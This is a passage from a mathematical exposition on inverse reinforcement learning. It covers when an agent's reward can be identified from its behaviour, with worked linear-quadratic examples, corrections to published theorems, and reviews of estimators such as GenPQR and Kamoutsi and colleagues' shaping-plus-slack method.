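The printed theorem has a sign slip in the last line, where the coefficient of s is −b₁(γμ_s + 1) instead of −b₁(γμ_s − 1). A simple case confirms the correction. If the state never changes, then μ_s = 1, μ_a = 0 and there is no noise, so with v(s) = s the term v − γP_a v is (1 − γ)s. The printed coefficient would give −(1 + γ)s. (The printed constant term has slips as well, but b₀ absorbs them.)

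### A reward that fits on paper but not in practice

Theorem 6 allows b₂ to be any real number. A worked case shows that this is too generous. Let s' = s + a + noise, where the noise has a fixed variance, and let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The observed policy has mean −0.5s and variance 1, so on average the agent moves halfway to zero at each step. Take v(s) = bs². The candidate rewards are

−(a + 0.5s)²/2 + b[s² − 0.9(s + a)²]

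plus a constant. Expanding this for several values of b gives:

| b | Candidate reward, up to a constant | Is the observed policy optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.025s² − 2.3sa − 1.4a² | Yes |
| 0 | −0.125s² − 0.5sa − 0.5a² | Yes |
| −0.4 | −0.165s² + 0.22sa − 0.14a² | Yes |
| −0.5 | −0.175s² + 0.4sa − 0.05a² | No |
| −1 | −0.225s² + 1.3sa + 0.4a² | No |

In every row, v solves the Bellman equation with entropy, and the policy formula returns the observed policy. But under the last reward, an agent that sets a = s earns 1.475s² at each step and doubles its state, so its discounted reward grows by a factor of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 per step and the total is infinite. A deterministic policy has an entropy of minus infinity, so the agent needs some randomness. If it draws a from a normal distribution with mean s and variance 1, its policy has the same entropy as the observed policy, and its total is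 still infinite.

The KL formula locates the boundary. With b negative, the leftover term −γᵀE[v(s_T)] equals |b|γᵀE[s_T²], which is a gain for any rival that drives the state away from zero fast enough. Against this stands the KL penalty for departing from the observed policy. If the rival multiplies the expected state by k at each step and keeps a variance of 1, the penalty per step is (k − 0.5)²s²/2. When 0.9k² > 1, both gain and penalty grow in proportion to (0.9k²)ᵀ, and the gain wins if

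|b| > (k − 0.5)²/(2(0.9k² − 1)).

The right side is smallest at k = 20/9, where it equals 31/72, or about 0.43. A rival that aims for 20/9 of its current state earns −(31/9)(b + 31/72)s² per step, apart from a constant. This term is negative when b > −31/72 and positive when b < −31/72.

The value 31/72 also appears in a second quadratic solution of the Bellman equation, (b + 31/72)s² plus a constant. The uniqueness proof does not exclude this solution, because it differs from the first by an unbounded function.

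For b above −31/72, the observed policy is optimal among all policies, including those that change over time. The proof applies the KL formula to the second solution and its own policy, which multiplies the expected state by 20/9 at each step. For these b, the second solution is a positive multiple of s² plus a constant, so its leftover term is a loss for any policy that lets the state grow. A policy can avoid an unlimited KL penalty only by staying close to the second policy, which makes the state grow too fast. Every policy for which γᵀE[s_T²] does not vanish therefore has a total of minus infinity. All other policies satisfy the vanishing-tail condition, so the original formula shows that they cannot do better than the observed policy.

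Theorem 6 as stated places no limit on b₂, but Cao and colleagues assume that no policy achieves an infinite expected reward, and this assumption excludes every b below −31/72. It still allows b = −31/72, where a policy with mean (11/9)s and variance 40/9 achieves a higher reward than the observed one. It is safer to check directly that v is the agent's value function.

The same calculation gives a general limit when the noise has a constant size. Let κ = μ_s + μ_a k₁ be the factor by which the observed policy multiplies the expected state, leaving aside any constant drift. If μ_a and κ are not zero and γκ² < 1, the valid rewards are those with

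b₂ > −(1 − γκ²)/(2γμ_a²k₃).

The limit is not obvious from the coefficients of the reward. In the row for b = −0.5, the coefficients of s² and a² are both negative, as in ordinary penalties for being off target and for effort, but the sa term still makes an infinite reward possible.

### Adding a second agent

A second agent with the same reward but a different environment can fix b₁ and b₂. By Theorem 7 of Cao and colleagues, each agent's policy confines the coefficients of s², sa and a² to a line in three dimensions. With the sign corrected, the directions of the lines are

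(γ(μ_s² + σ_s²) − 1, 2γ(μ_sμ_a + σ_sσ_a), γ(μ_a² + σ_a²)) for the quadratic coefficients and

(γμ_s − 1, γμ_a) for the coefficients of s and a.

If the two agents' lines are not parallel in either case, at most one quadratic reward fits both policies, up to a constant. The printed condition requires only that the directions differ as unit vectors. It should also exclude opposite directions, since those give parallel lines too.

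The sign slip can make the printed theorem give the wrong answer. Suppose both agents have γ = 0.9, with s' = s + a + noise for the first and s' = 10a + noise for the second. The printed directions for the linear coefficients are (1.9, 0.9) and (1, 9), which are not parallel, so the reward is identified according to the printed theorem. The correct directions are (−0.1, 0.9) and (−1, 9), which are parallel, so the reward is not identified. Adding 0.1s − 0.9a to the reward changes neither policy because it is a shaping term for both agents, with v(s) = s for the first and v(s) = 0.1s for the second.

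Cao and colleagues state in Corollary 5 that two different discount factors are always enough in this model. This is correct if μ_a is not zero. If the action affects only the size of the noise, as in s' = s + aZ, the agent cannot influence the expected future state. A reward proportional to s then has no effect on behaviour at any discount factor, so the observer cannot detect it.

In the worked case, lowering γ to 0.5 distinguishes the candidate rewards. An agent with the reward for b = 0 keeps the same policy, because that reward is log π and the agent is indifferent between future states. An agent with the reward for b = 1 now has a policy with mean −0.73s and variance 0.54. It is less willing to stay far from zero for the sake of later rewards.

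For s' = s + a + noise, the restriction to quadratic rewards is not even necessary. Suppose that bounded functions w and w̃ describe a change in reward that neither agent's policy reveals, so that w − γP_a w = w̃ − γ̃P_a w̃ for every s and a. Both expectations depend only on s + a, so we can rearrange this as

w(s) − w̃(s) = a function of s + a.

Varying a with s fixed shows that the right side is a constant, so w and w̃ differ by a constant. When γ ≠ γ̃, the average of w over the noise is therefore the same wherever the noise is centred. If the noise is normal, this is possible only when w is constant almost everywhere. Among rewards that differ by bounded v, the two policies therefore determine the reward up to a constant, except on a set of states with total length zero.

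Cao and colleagues also ask when a single policy is consistent with a reward that ignores the action. Their Corollary 6 gives the condition

k₁ = −(μ_sμ_a + σ_sσ_a)/(μ_a² + σ_a²),

and such a reward is then unique up to a constant, again if μ_a is not zero. For s' = s + a + noise the condition is k₁ = −1. An agent that cares only about where it is, and pays nothing for moving, aims straight for the best position at every step. With k₃ = 1, k₂ = 0 and γ = 0.9, the reward is −(5/9)s². The agent in the worked case moves only halfway, so no quadratic reward that depends on the state alone explains its behaviour.

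### Learning the reward from finite data

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the policy exactly. With only a sample of behaviour, the observer has to estimate the policy, and the error in the inferred reward depends on how accurate that estimate is and on how sensitive the reward is to errors in it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes an estimator called GenPQR for data consisting of states, actions and next states. To pick out one reward from the many that fit, the user supplies a reference policy q and the average reward g(s) that q would earn in each state. GenPQR then takes three steps:

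1. Estimate log π by any method that predicts actions from states.
2. Estimate the Q-function of q for the reward log π − g, using repeated regression on the observed transitions.
3. Subtract from this Q-function its average under q in each state, and add g.

If g is correct and the agent fits the model with known λ and γ, the exact version of this procedure returns the true reward. This also holds for continuous actions, with integrals in place of sums. If λ is unknown, the policy determines only r/λ.

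The error bound has a separate term for each step, with all errors measured as root-mean-square averages over the observed states and actions. In the best case, where the observed actions come from q and the states from q's long-run distribution, the error in the reward is at most the error in the Q-function step plus 1/(1 − γ) times the error in log π. At γ = 0.9 that factor is 10. If q takes some action four times as often as the observed agent does, and the coverage of states is still ideal, the factor rises to 38.

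With continuous actions, q cannot put all its weight on a single action, such as "do nothing", because the ratio of q to π would then be infinite and the bound vacuous. The earlier method DeepPQR relies on such an action, whose reward must be known.

Under standard conditions on the regression methods, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the statistical error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observed transitions. If the regression method cannot represent the Q-functions that arise during the computation, there is also an error that more data cannot remove. The bound also contains a factor 1/√p, where p is a lower limit on the probability of every action. In the first section's example, where the Q-values of two actions differ by 1, this factor is about 2 for λ = 1 and about 150 for λ = 0.1. (The bound is on the error in r/λ, so for λ = 0.1 the error in r itself is ten times smaller.)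 Nearly deterministic agents are hard to learn from because their data contain few of the mistakes needed to estimate how much the Q-values differ.

The experiments use simulated agents with five-dimensional continuous states and between 5 and 40 actions. In one comparison with 1,000 training trajectories of 10 steps, three methods start from the same estimate of the policy. The mean squared error in the reward is 0.63 for GenPQR, 0.79 for DeepPQR and 3.40 for using log π as the reward. All three fit the observed behaviour equally well, so the differences come entirely from how they choose among the rewards that fit. A better estimate of the policy reduces GenPQR's error to 0.37.

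As the number of actions rises to 40 with the amount of data fixed, DeepPQR's error climbs above 4 while GenPQR's stays below 0.5. DeepPQR does worse because it learns only from uses of its one special action, which become rarer as the number of actions grows. The test conditions are favourable, since the simulated agents follow the assumed model exactly and the true reward satisfies the normalisation.

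*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also estimates the policy first, by penalised maximum likelihood, but then reconstructs a reward by least squares. It gives finite-sample guarantees for this combination.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead get uniqueness by restricting the class of rewards. Their reward is a weighted sum of d known, bounded features, the horizon is finite, and the states and actions can be continuous. The weights are identifiable if and only if no combination of the features, with weights that are not all zero, equals a shaping term with probability one. Their estimator chooses the weights that minimise the gap between the expert's total reward plus entropy and the optimum.

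The squared error in the weights provably shrinks like 1/n, where n is now the number of expert trajectories, so halving the error itself takes four times as much data. This squared error counts each combination of weights according to how strongly it affects behaviour. A combination that is almost a shaping term has little effect, so its own error can be much larger. If the smallest such effect is 0.01, the ordinary squared error can be up to 100 times the weighted one.

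The guarantee holds even if no reward in the class explains the expert. In that case, the estimate approaches the weights whose policy is closest to the expert's in KL divergence. If some reward in the class explains the expert and transitions are deterministic, no estimator can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors.

When transitions are random, maximum likelihood and the method of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour agree given unlimited data, but can give different answers on a finite sample. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect maximum likelihood to be more accurate when the model is correct, but they show, with an example of two states and two actions, that its objective can have more than one local minimum. Their own objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. It is still not known, even for small finite environments, whether any method is both as accurate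 as possible and practical to compute.

Neither error bound covers the linear-quadratic-Gaussian model, because its features are unbounded and its policy's action density has no positive lower bound. Restricting states and actions to a bounded region would satisfy both requirements, but it would change the agent's problem near the edges, and the policy would no longer be exactly normal.

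## Inferring rewards from exactly optimal behaviour

An entropy-regularised agent takes worse actions less often, so an observer can infer how bad each mistake is from how often the agent makes it. An exactly optimal agent makes no mistakes. However long observers watch it, they learn only that no other action is better than the one it takes in each state, and not how much worse the others are. Much of the theory comes from control engineering, where agents minimise a cost, so from here on we use costs c = −r instead of rewards.

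### Linear controllers and quadratic costs

Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014), in *Linear conic optimization for inverse optimal control*, credit Kalman with introducing the problem. Given a linear controller, which sets the action to a fixed multiple of the state, the problem is to determine whether any quadratic cost makes that controller optimal, and how many do.

A small case shows both sides of it. Take s' = s + a + noise from the previous section, with γ = 0.9, and an expert that always takes exactly a = −0.5s. Suppose the observer knows that the cost has the form qs² + ρa² with q and ρ positive. The value function, now the lowest expected cost from each state, is ps² plus a constant, for some p > 0. The best action minimises ρa² + 0.9p(s + a)², so it is

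a = −0.9p s/(ρ + 0.9p).

This equals −0.5s only if ρ = 0.9p, and the Bellman equation then gives q = 0.55p. The cost must be a positive multiple of 0.55s² + 0.9a², so the data determine it up to scale.

Some controllers are not optimal for any cost function of this form. For an expert with a = −ks, the same steps give ρ = 0.9p(1 − k)/k, which is positive only when k lies between 0 and 1. An expert with k = 1.2 overshoots zero at every step, which is not optimal here if effort is penalised. If we know that this expert is exactly optimal, its behaviour therefore rules out the whole class of cost functions.

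The uniqueness depends on the absence of a cross term. If the cost may also contain a multiple of sa, every cost

b[s² − 0.9(s + a)²] + h(a + 0.5s)²

fits, for any h > 0 and any b within the limit derived in the previous section. For an entropy-regularised agent with known λ, the variance of the actions fixes h. An exact optimiser's actions have no variance, so h stays free.

With more than one state variable, forbidding cross terms between state and action is not enough to identify the reward. Suppose a machine has two independent axes, each with the dynamics above and the controller a = −0.5s. Any positive weights w₁ and w₂ on the costs of the two axes give the same behaviour, because the machine can minimise each axis's cost separately.

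The ambiguity can also arise when nothing decouples. Let x be a position and y a velocity, so that the next position is x + y and the next velocity is y + a, plus noise. The action does not affect the next position, so a shaping term built from a function of position contains no a at all. Adding 0.5[x² − 0.9(x + y)²] to the cost x² + y² + a² gives

1.05x² − 0.9xy + 0.55y² + a².

Both costs are positive away from the origin, so the vanishing-tail condition holds for every policy of finite cost, and the two costs therefore have the same optimal controller. An observer who knew that the cost had no xy term could rule out the second one.

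Control theorists have kept working on this problem. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) cites a 1973 paper by Jameson and Kreindler, a 2018 paper by Jean and Maslovskaya on the linear-quadratic case, and a 2024 paper by Zhang and Ringh. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) proposes a sufficient condition for a unique quadratic cost in continuous time.

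### Shaping plus slack

For general costs on compact state and action spaces, Kamoutsi and colleagues characterise every cost that makes an expert optimal. Such a cost has the form

c(s,a) = u(s) − γ(P_au)(s) + slack(s,a),

where u is some function of the state, and the slack is non-negative everywhere and zero wherever the expert goes. The first two terms are a shaping term. (They turn into γP_aΦ − Φ with Φ = u when we change the sign back to rewards.)

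The proof uses linear programming. Finding the best policy amounts to choosing an occupancy measure with the lowest average cost, and both the cost and the constraints on the measure are linear. Every such problem has a dual, which looks for the highest lower bound on the cost. To see where lower bounds come from, take any bounded u with

u(s) − γ(P_au)(s) ≤ c(s,a) for all s and a,

and add up both sides along the path of any policy, discounting as usual. The left side cancels in sequence and leaves the average of u over starting states. No policy can cost less than that.

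The optimal value function V satisfies the inequality by the Bellman equation, and the lower bound it gives is the cost of the best policy. The best lower bound therefore equals the lowest cost, which is strong duality. An expert is optimal exactly when its cost equals this bound, meaning that its expected discounted slack is zero. Since slack is never negative, it must then be zero at almost every state-action pair the expert visits, a condition called complementary slackness in linear programming.

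If a cost has the stated form for some bounded u, the expert is optimal, whatever the state space. The converse requires V to belong to the class of functions allowed for u, and Kamoutsi and colleagues allow only Lipschitz functions. On the doubling circle from the section on state spaces, with cost cos(2πs) and a uniform starting point, every policy is optimal, but the only continuous u that certifies this is V itself, which is not Lipschitz. Their theorem therefore fails here, but it holds if u only has to be continuous.

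In finite environments, the optimality-preserving changes of Skalse and colleagues have the same structure, with Ψ = −u. Their agent uses all of its optimal actions, so any action it doesn't use must be worse, and they therefore require strictly positive slack for every action that is not optimal. Kamoutsi and colleagues assume only that whatever the expert does is optimal, so slack may be zero at actions the expert never takes. It may also be zero everywhere, in which case all policies have the same cost.

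The feasible set is a convex cone, which means that adding two feasible costs, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another feasible cost. If an expert's behaviour is optimal for speed alone and also for comfort alone, it is optimal for every mixture of the two.

### One habit, several explanations

Let states and actions both range from 0 to 1, and let the action be the next position, so s' = a. The expert always halves its position, a = s/2, and γ = 0.9. For any bounded u and any non-negative function h, the cost

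c(s,a) = u(s) − 0.9u(a) + h(s,a)(a − s/2)²

makes the expert optimal. The squared form is less special than it looks. A smooth non-negative slack that is zero at s/2 has zero slope there, so Taylor's theorem puts it in this form whenever s/2 is not at the edge of the action range.

| u(s) | h | Cost | What the agent pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (a − s/2)² | Departing from the halving rule |
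| s² | 1.8 | 0.55s² + 0.9(a − s)² | Being away from 0, and moving |
| s² | 180 | The same plus 178.2(a − s/2)² | Both of these, and heavily for departing from the rule |
| s² | 0 | s² − 0.9a² | Nothing that depends on its choices overall |

The second row uses the quadratic cost found earlier, with a − s as the size of the move. It describes an agent that wants to be at 0 and dislikes moving, while the first row describes an agent attached to a routine. If γ falls to 0.5, the agent attached to its routine still halves its position, but the other agent moves only 32% of the way to 0, because the reduction in future costs no longer justifies as large a move.

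The value of h determines how much a mistake reduces the reward. Staying at 1 for one step, when the expert would move to 0.5, reduces it by an extra 0.45 in the second row and 45 in the third. Perfect demonstrations don't help someone decide how much to spend on preventing such mistakes.

### Ruling out empty costs

A learner that searches the whole feasible set may return zero or a pure shaping term, which fits any behaviour and so doesn't explain the expert's. To prevent this, Kamoutsi and colleagues require the slack to integrate to 1, as described earlier. If the start distribution gives positive probability to every open set, this normalisation excludes all pure shaping costs, not only constant ones. This is because u never exceeds the value function V, and the two have the same average over starting states when the expert is optimal. Since both are continuous, they must then be equal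 everywhere. For a shaping cost, the slack computed from V is zero, so it cannot integrate to 1.

In the halving example, (a − s/2)² integrates to 1/6 over the unit square, so a constant h must equal 6. This excludes the last row of the table. The other explanations remain possible after rescaling, because both 6(a − s/2)² and 1.83s² + 3(a − s)² satisfy the constraint. The constraint also allows any bounded Lipschitz u, and any h that varies with s and a as long as the slack still integrates to 1. It fixes the overall scale of the slack and makes it positive somewhere, but doesn't help identify which of the remaining costs is the expert's.

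Real computations satisfy the conditions only approximately. Kamoutsi and colleagues therefore allow the slack to fall as low as −ε, and its expected discounted total along the expert's path to be as large as ε. They prove that a cost passes this relaxed test exactly when the expert comes within

(2 − γ)ε/(1 − γ)

of the lowest possible cost. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 11, and at γ = 0.99 it is 101. The result measures how well the learned cost explains the expert and does not limit the distance between that cost and the true one.

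They also guarantee that, for each cost in the relaxed set, the policy optimised for that cost does nearly as well as the expert under some feasible cost. This is meant to show that the relaxed set is not too large, but it would hold for any cost at all, because the zero cost is feasible and every policy does equally well under it.

### From infinitely many unknowns to a computation

To make the problem finite, Kamoutsi and colleagues write c and u as weighted sums of chosen basis functions, with the absolute values of each set of weights adding up to at most θ. They then look for the smallest ε such that

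- the slack is at least −ε at every state and action,
- its expected discounted total along the expert's path is at most ε,
- it integrates to 1.

All of this is linear in the weights. If the basis can represent the true cost and its value function exactly, and the true slack is scaled to integrate to 1, the best ε is zero. Otherwise the best ε is at most a constant times the error of the best approximation, measured as the largest error in the functions plus the largest error in their slopes. The printed formula for this constant contains the dimension of the state-action space where the proof requires its volume. For a space of volume 1 with γ = 0.9, basis functions between −1 and 1, and transitions that do not stretch distances, the constant is large, approaching about 1,170 as θ grows.

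Kamoutsi and colleagues note that a large ε in practice is a sign that the basis is too small. It could equally mean that the expert isn't optimal.

There are still infinitely many constraints, one for each state and action. Kamoutsi and colleagues impose the constraint on the slack only at N randomly drawn points. The slack cannot change faster than a known rate L, so a solution that violates the constraint by more than some tolerance at one point also violates it everywhere within a distance of the tolerance divided by L. A large enough random sample will probably include a point in any such region, and the solution must satisfy the constraint at every sampled point, so violations larger than the tolerance are unlikely.

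The required sample size N depends on the probability of the smallest ball, which shrinks like its radius raised to the dimension of the state-action space. With one state variable and one action variable, halving the tolerance multiplies N by about 4. A robot arm with seven joints has 21 dimensions (seven positions, seven velocities and seven motor commands), so halving the tolerance multiplies N by about two million. Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest that drawing the points from the expert's occupancy measure might scale better, but leave this to future work.

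When the expert's policy and the dynamics are unknown, the learner also needs expert trajectories and a simulator that returns a next state for any chosen state and action. The number of trajectories in their theorem grows like 1/ε² and does not depend directly on the dimension. But for nine cost functions bounded by 1, γ = 0.9, an accuracy of 0.1, 90% confidence and the smallest permitted θ on a space of volume 1, the formula gives about 470 million trajectories.

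Their experiments suggest that far smaller samples are enough. The test problem has dynamics s' = −1.5s + a + noise, with states, actions and noise restricted to [−10, 10], a true cost of s² + a², and γ = 0.99. The basis has three powers of s for u and nine products of powers of s and a for c. Over 1,000 runs, the share of learned costs that passed the relaxed test rose with the number of sampled constraints, and the method reached a given success rate with far fewer samples than the theorem requires. The expert's total cost under the average learned cost was also close to the lowest achievable.

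These measurements concern whether the learned cost explains the expert. None of them compares it with s² + a², and such a comparison could easily have come out badly. Ignoring the truncation at the edges, we can add 0.5[s² − 0.99(a − 1.5s)²] to the true cost and get

0.386s² + 1.485sa + 0.505a²

apart from a constant. The basis contains this cost too. Its slack is identical to the true one, so the program scores the two equally even with perfect data. When several solutions tie, Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest taking the one with the smallest weights. This makes the answer unique, but the expert's preferences need not have small weights.

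### Finitely many actions and a margin

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, exclude empty rewards in a different way. States range from −1 to 1, there are finitely many actions, and the reward (they do not use costs) depends on the state alone. The learner knows the expert's policy and can sample the dynamics from any state. Relabelling the actions, they let the expert take action a₁ everywhere. Since all actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, a₁ is strictly best when

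(P_{a₁}V)(s) > (P_aV)(s) for every s and every other action a,

where V is the expert's value function. V is linear in the reward, so these are linear inequalities.

They write the reward as a weighted sum of basis functions and minimise the sum of the absolute weights, subject to the left side exceeding the right by at least 1 at each point of a grid. This margin rules out the zero reward and every other reward under which the actions tie. The margin would not work with a continuum of actions and continuous rewards and dynamics, because the expert's advantage over nearby actions shrinks to zero as those actions approach the expert's. Kamoutsi and colleagues avoid this problem by integrating the slack.

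How much data the method needs depends on the separability β, a margin that some reward can achieve in every state when its absolute weights sum to 1. With k basis functions and a failure probability of δ, the number of samples is of order

k² log(k/δ)/(β − gρ)²,

where g is the grid spacing and ρ limits how fast the expert's advantage changes with the state. For sufficiently smooth transitions, Dexter and colleagues simplify this to order β⁻³ log(1/(βδ)), so halving the margin takes about eight times as much data.

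The theorem writes the transition operator as an infinite matrix in the chosen orthonormal basis and requires the absolute values in each row to sum to at most Δ, where Δ < 1/(2γ). This condition is stronger than it appears. A transition operator leaves constant functions unchanged, so if the basis includes a constant function, as a trigonometric basis does, one row sums to 1 and Δ must be at least 1. The theorem then applies only when γ is below 0.5, which means that a reward two steps away must count for less than a quarter as much as an immediate one.

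The main experiment falls outside this range. It uses randomly generated polynomial transitions with three actions, γ = 0.7 and 1/β = 26.5, and Dexter and colleagues report Δ = 1.45, where the theorem would allow at most 0.71. As predicted, log(1/δ) still rose linearly with the number of samples divided by k², for several values of k, so the method may well work more widely than the proof shows. In these tests, a reward is "correct" if a₁ is optimal under it.

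Dexter and colleagues also run into exponential growth with the dimension of the state. They avoid it by assuming that the state splits into small components that move independently once the agent has chosen an action. If a separate reward explains the expert's choices in each component, the sum of these rewards explains the expert overall. Their proof also works for a weighted sum with any positive weights, so, as with the machine with two axes, the demonstrations do not determine the relative importance of the components.

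### Continuous time and a limit on speed

The method of Kamoutsi and colleagues is a discrete-time, stochastic counterpart of earlier work by Pauwels and colleagues. There the state moves deterministically at rate f(s,a) until it reaches a target set, and future costs are not discounted. A cost c is feasible if there are differentiable functions v for which

c + ∇v · f

is non-negative everywhere and zero along the expert's trajectories, to any desired accuracy. In addition, v must be at most zero on the target set and equal zero, again approximately, at the endpoints the expert reaches. The approximation is needed because the true value function may have a kink.

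Pauwels and colleagues describe two families of solutions that they regard as mathematical artefacts. If a continuous function g is zero at every state and action the expert visits, g² is a feasible cost. For an expert with a continuous policy, g can be the difference between the agent's action and the expert's, which gives the routine-following cost from the table. Every continuous policy is therefore optimal for some cost that is not pure shaping, so observing such a policy cannot refute the assumption that the agent is an optimiser.

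The other family consists of the costs ∇g · f, which are the continuous-time shaping terms without discounting. Pauwels and colleagues state that these fit any trajectories. This is true if g has the same value at every permitted endpoint. But if the target set is {0, 1} and g(s) = s, the total cost is the final position minus the starting position, so an expert that ends at 1 when it could have reached 0 is not optimal.

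Demonstrations from more starting points narrow the feasible set of costs, while tighter restrictions on what the agent can do widen it. If the agent has no choice at all, every cost is consistent with its behaviour.

Their example shows how a restriction can hide the cost. An agent on a line from −1 to 1 must reach 0, its speed |a| cannot exceed 1, and it pays 1 + αa²/2 per unit of time, for some unknown α ≥ 0. At constant speed, each unit of distance costs

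1/|a| + α|a|/2.

For α above 2, the optimal speed is √(2/α), which is below the limit. An observer who sees a speed of 0.5 concludes that α = 8. For α between 0 and 2, the agent would do best to travel at the limit or faster, so it travels at exactly 1. An observer who sees that speed learns only that α is between 0 and 2. If the agent's speed varies along the way, no α makes its behaviour optimal.

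## Making the reward unique, and testing whether the answer is stable

As shown earlier, each bounded value function v gives a reward that fits an entropy-regularised agent's policy:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ(P_a v)(s).

To identify a single reward, an observer needs to know something besides the policy. This may be the reward of one action, the fact that the reward does not depend on actions, or how the same agent behaves with another discount factor or in another environment. Each of these gives linear equations for v. With finitely many states, the coefficients of these equations form a matrix whose rank determines whether v is unique.

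On an infinite state space, the matrix becomes a linear operator on bounded functions. Counting ranks no longer works, so we have to determine directly which functions the operator sends to zero. Uniqueness also no longer guarantees stability. If a matrix sends only constants to zero, there is a limit on how much inverting it magnifies errors, leaving constants aside. An operator with the same property may have no such limit. In that case, exact data still determine the reward up to a constant, but a tiny error in the data can change the answer by any amount.

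### Fixing the reward of one action

Suppose we know that some action a₀ earns nothing in any state, as when a customer declines to buy. This is a standard normalisation in the economics of dynamic discrete choice. Setting r(s,a₀) = 0 in the formula gives

v − γP_{a₀}v = −λ log π(a₀|s).

In a finite environment the matrix I − γP_{a₀} is always invertible. On any other space, if the right-hand side is bounded, we can substitute the equation into itself again and again to get

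v = Σₜ γᵗ(P_{a₀})ᵗ(−λ log π(a₀|·)).

v(s) is what an agent would collect by starting from s and always taking a₀, if its reward in each state s′ were −λ log π(a₀|s′). By the earlier bound on the size of a potential, an error of at most ε in λ log π(a₀|s) changes v by at most ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.001 changes v by at most 0.01. If the log-probabilities of the other actions are equally accurate, the reward is off by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.02 in this example, so identification is stable on every state space.

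The solution is unique only among bounded functions, as the stay-or-move example showed. With a continuum of actions, there is a second condition: the density at the single point a₀ means little unless the density is continuous there. GenPQR, the estimator described earlier, avoids the second problem by applying its assumption to a reference policy instead of the single action a₀.

The method's weak point is its normalisation. If the true reward of a₀ is g(s), the inferred reward is wrong by a shaping term whose potential depends on g. This error is only a constant shift if g is constant, but if g varies across states, the inferred reward may fail in other settings even though it still reproduces the observed policy perfectly.

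Take the worked linear-quadratic case again, where the next state is s + a + noise, γ = 0.9 and the agent moves halfway to zero on average. Assuming that staying put pays nothing anywhere selects the reward

−2.75sa − 1.625a².

An agent with this reward is rewarded for moving towards zero and not penalised for standing still far from it. If the real agent dislikes being far from zero, the normalisation has produced a reward that leads to the right behaviour but misrepresents the agent's motive.

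### Rewards that do not depend on the action

If the reward depends only on the state, the formula for r must give the same number for every action. Subtracting the version for a₀ from the version for a gives

λ log[π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)] = γ((P_a − P_{a₀})v)(s).

Cao and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that a finite environment admits an action-independent reward exactly when some v solves these equations for all actions. With three or more actions there are more equations than unknowns, so most policies have no solution, and an observer can use the equations to test whether the reward is independent of the action. When no exact solution exists, they suggest using least squares to pick a reward that, in a certain sense, depends on the action as little as possible.

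Their Corollary 3 is the uniqueness condition from the section on state spaces, which requires that P_a w be the same for every action only when w is constant. Both results carry over to bounded functions on any space. The first follows by substitution into the formula for r. For the second, suppose P_a w is the same for every action but w is not constant. Adding w to v changes the reward by w − γP_a w, which does not depend on the action. This change is not constant, because the only bounded solution of w − γP_a w = c, for a constant c, is a constant function.

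In finite environments, the graph test from the same section, which checks whether chains of links join all the states, can sometimes replace this condition. Fu, Luo and Levine proposed an earlier version of the test in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Cao and colleagues object that the role of the actions in that version is unclear, and that the test is too weak on some readings. For example, if the agent has only one action, all states may be linked, but an observer learns nothing about the reward by watching the agent take that action.

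Their Corollary 4 extends the test from deterministic to random transitions if each state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states. Their result for finite horizons has the same condition.

On a continuum, the graph test can reject rewards that continuity makes identifiable, as in the noise-free circle. With noise, it can also accept rewards that are not identifiable. Let the state be an angle s on a circle of length 2π, let the actions be a = 0 and a = 1, and let the next state be s + a plus noise spread evenly over half the circle. Any two nearby states are linked, so chains of links join all the states and the test accepts the reward. But cos 2s completes a full cycle on every half circle, so its expected value at the next state is zero under either action. Adding cos 2s to the reward therefore changes v by cos 2s and leaves the policy unchanged.

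The extended test doesn't apply here, because two actions, like any finite set of actions, cannot have as many independent effects as there are next states on an arc. On a continuum with noise, we therefore have to study the operators P_a − P_{a₀} themselves.

### Two discount factors

Cao and colleagues' two-environment theorem for finite spaces, described earlier, requires certain equations to have only constant solutions. When the environments differ only in their discount factors γ and γ̃, this requirement becomes simpler, and the argument works for bounded functions on any space.

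Suppose the same change in reward is invisible under both discount factors. Then there are bounded functions w and w̃ with

w − γP_a w = w̃ − γ̃P_a w̃ for every a.

Let u = γw − γ̃w̃. Rearranging gives w − w̃ = P_a u. The left side does not depend on a, so P_a u is the same for every action. If only constants have this property, then u is some constant c, and w − w̃ = P_a c = c. Solving these two equations gives w = c(1 − γ̃)/(γ − γ̃), so w and the change in reward are both constant.

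For the converse, take a non-constant bounded u for which P_a u is the same function h for every action. Then

w = (u − γ̃h)/(γ − γ̃) and w̃ = (u − γh)/(γ − γ̃)

satisfy the original equations. The resulting change in reward isn't constant, since a constant change would force w, w̃ and u to be constant. Two discount factors are therefore enough exactly when constants are the only functions invisible to every P_a − P_{a₀}.

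This is the same condition as for an action-independent reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) found this match for finite environments, where the condition is that the stacked matrices P_a − P_{a₀} have rank |S| − 1. However, with one policy the observer must assume that the reward doesn't depend on actions, while a second discount factor also identifies rewards that do.

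If the condition fails, observing behaviour under two discount factors may still be enough to predict it under a third. Rolland and colleagues prove this for finite environments in which the transition matrix of some action commutes with those of all the others. The proof carries over to bounded functions because it uses only discounted sums of powers of P_{a₀}, which converge. On the circle with half-circle noise, the order of two moves doesn't matter, so the operators commute. An observer with two discount factors can't detect a cos 2s term in the reward there, but the term doesn't affect behaviour at any discount factor.

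### A unique answer that nobody can compute

Now replace the half-circle noise by Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and keep the actions 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Averaging over the noise multiplies a wave of frequency k, such as cos ks, by exp(−k²/2), and the action only shifts it. The difference P₁ − P₀ therefore multiplies the size of the wave by

2|sin(k/2)| exp(−k²/2).

For whole numbers k, this is zero only when k = 0, because k/2 is not a multiple of π for any other k. Constants are therefore the only invisible functions (up to sets of length zero), so the policy determines an action-independent reward up to a constant.

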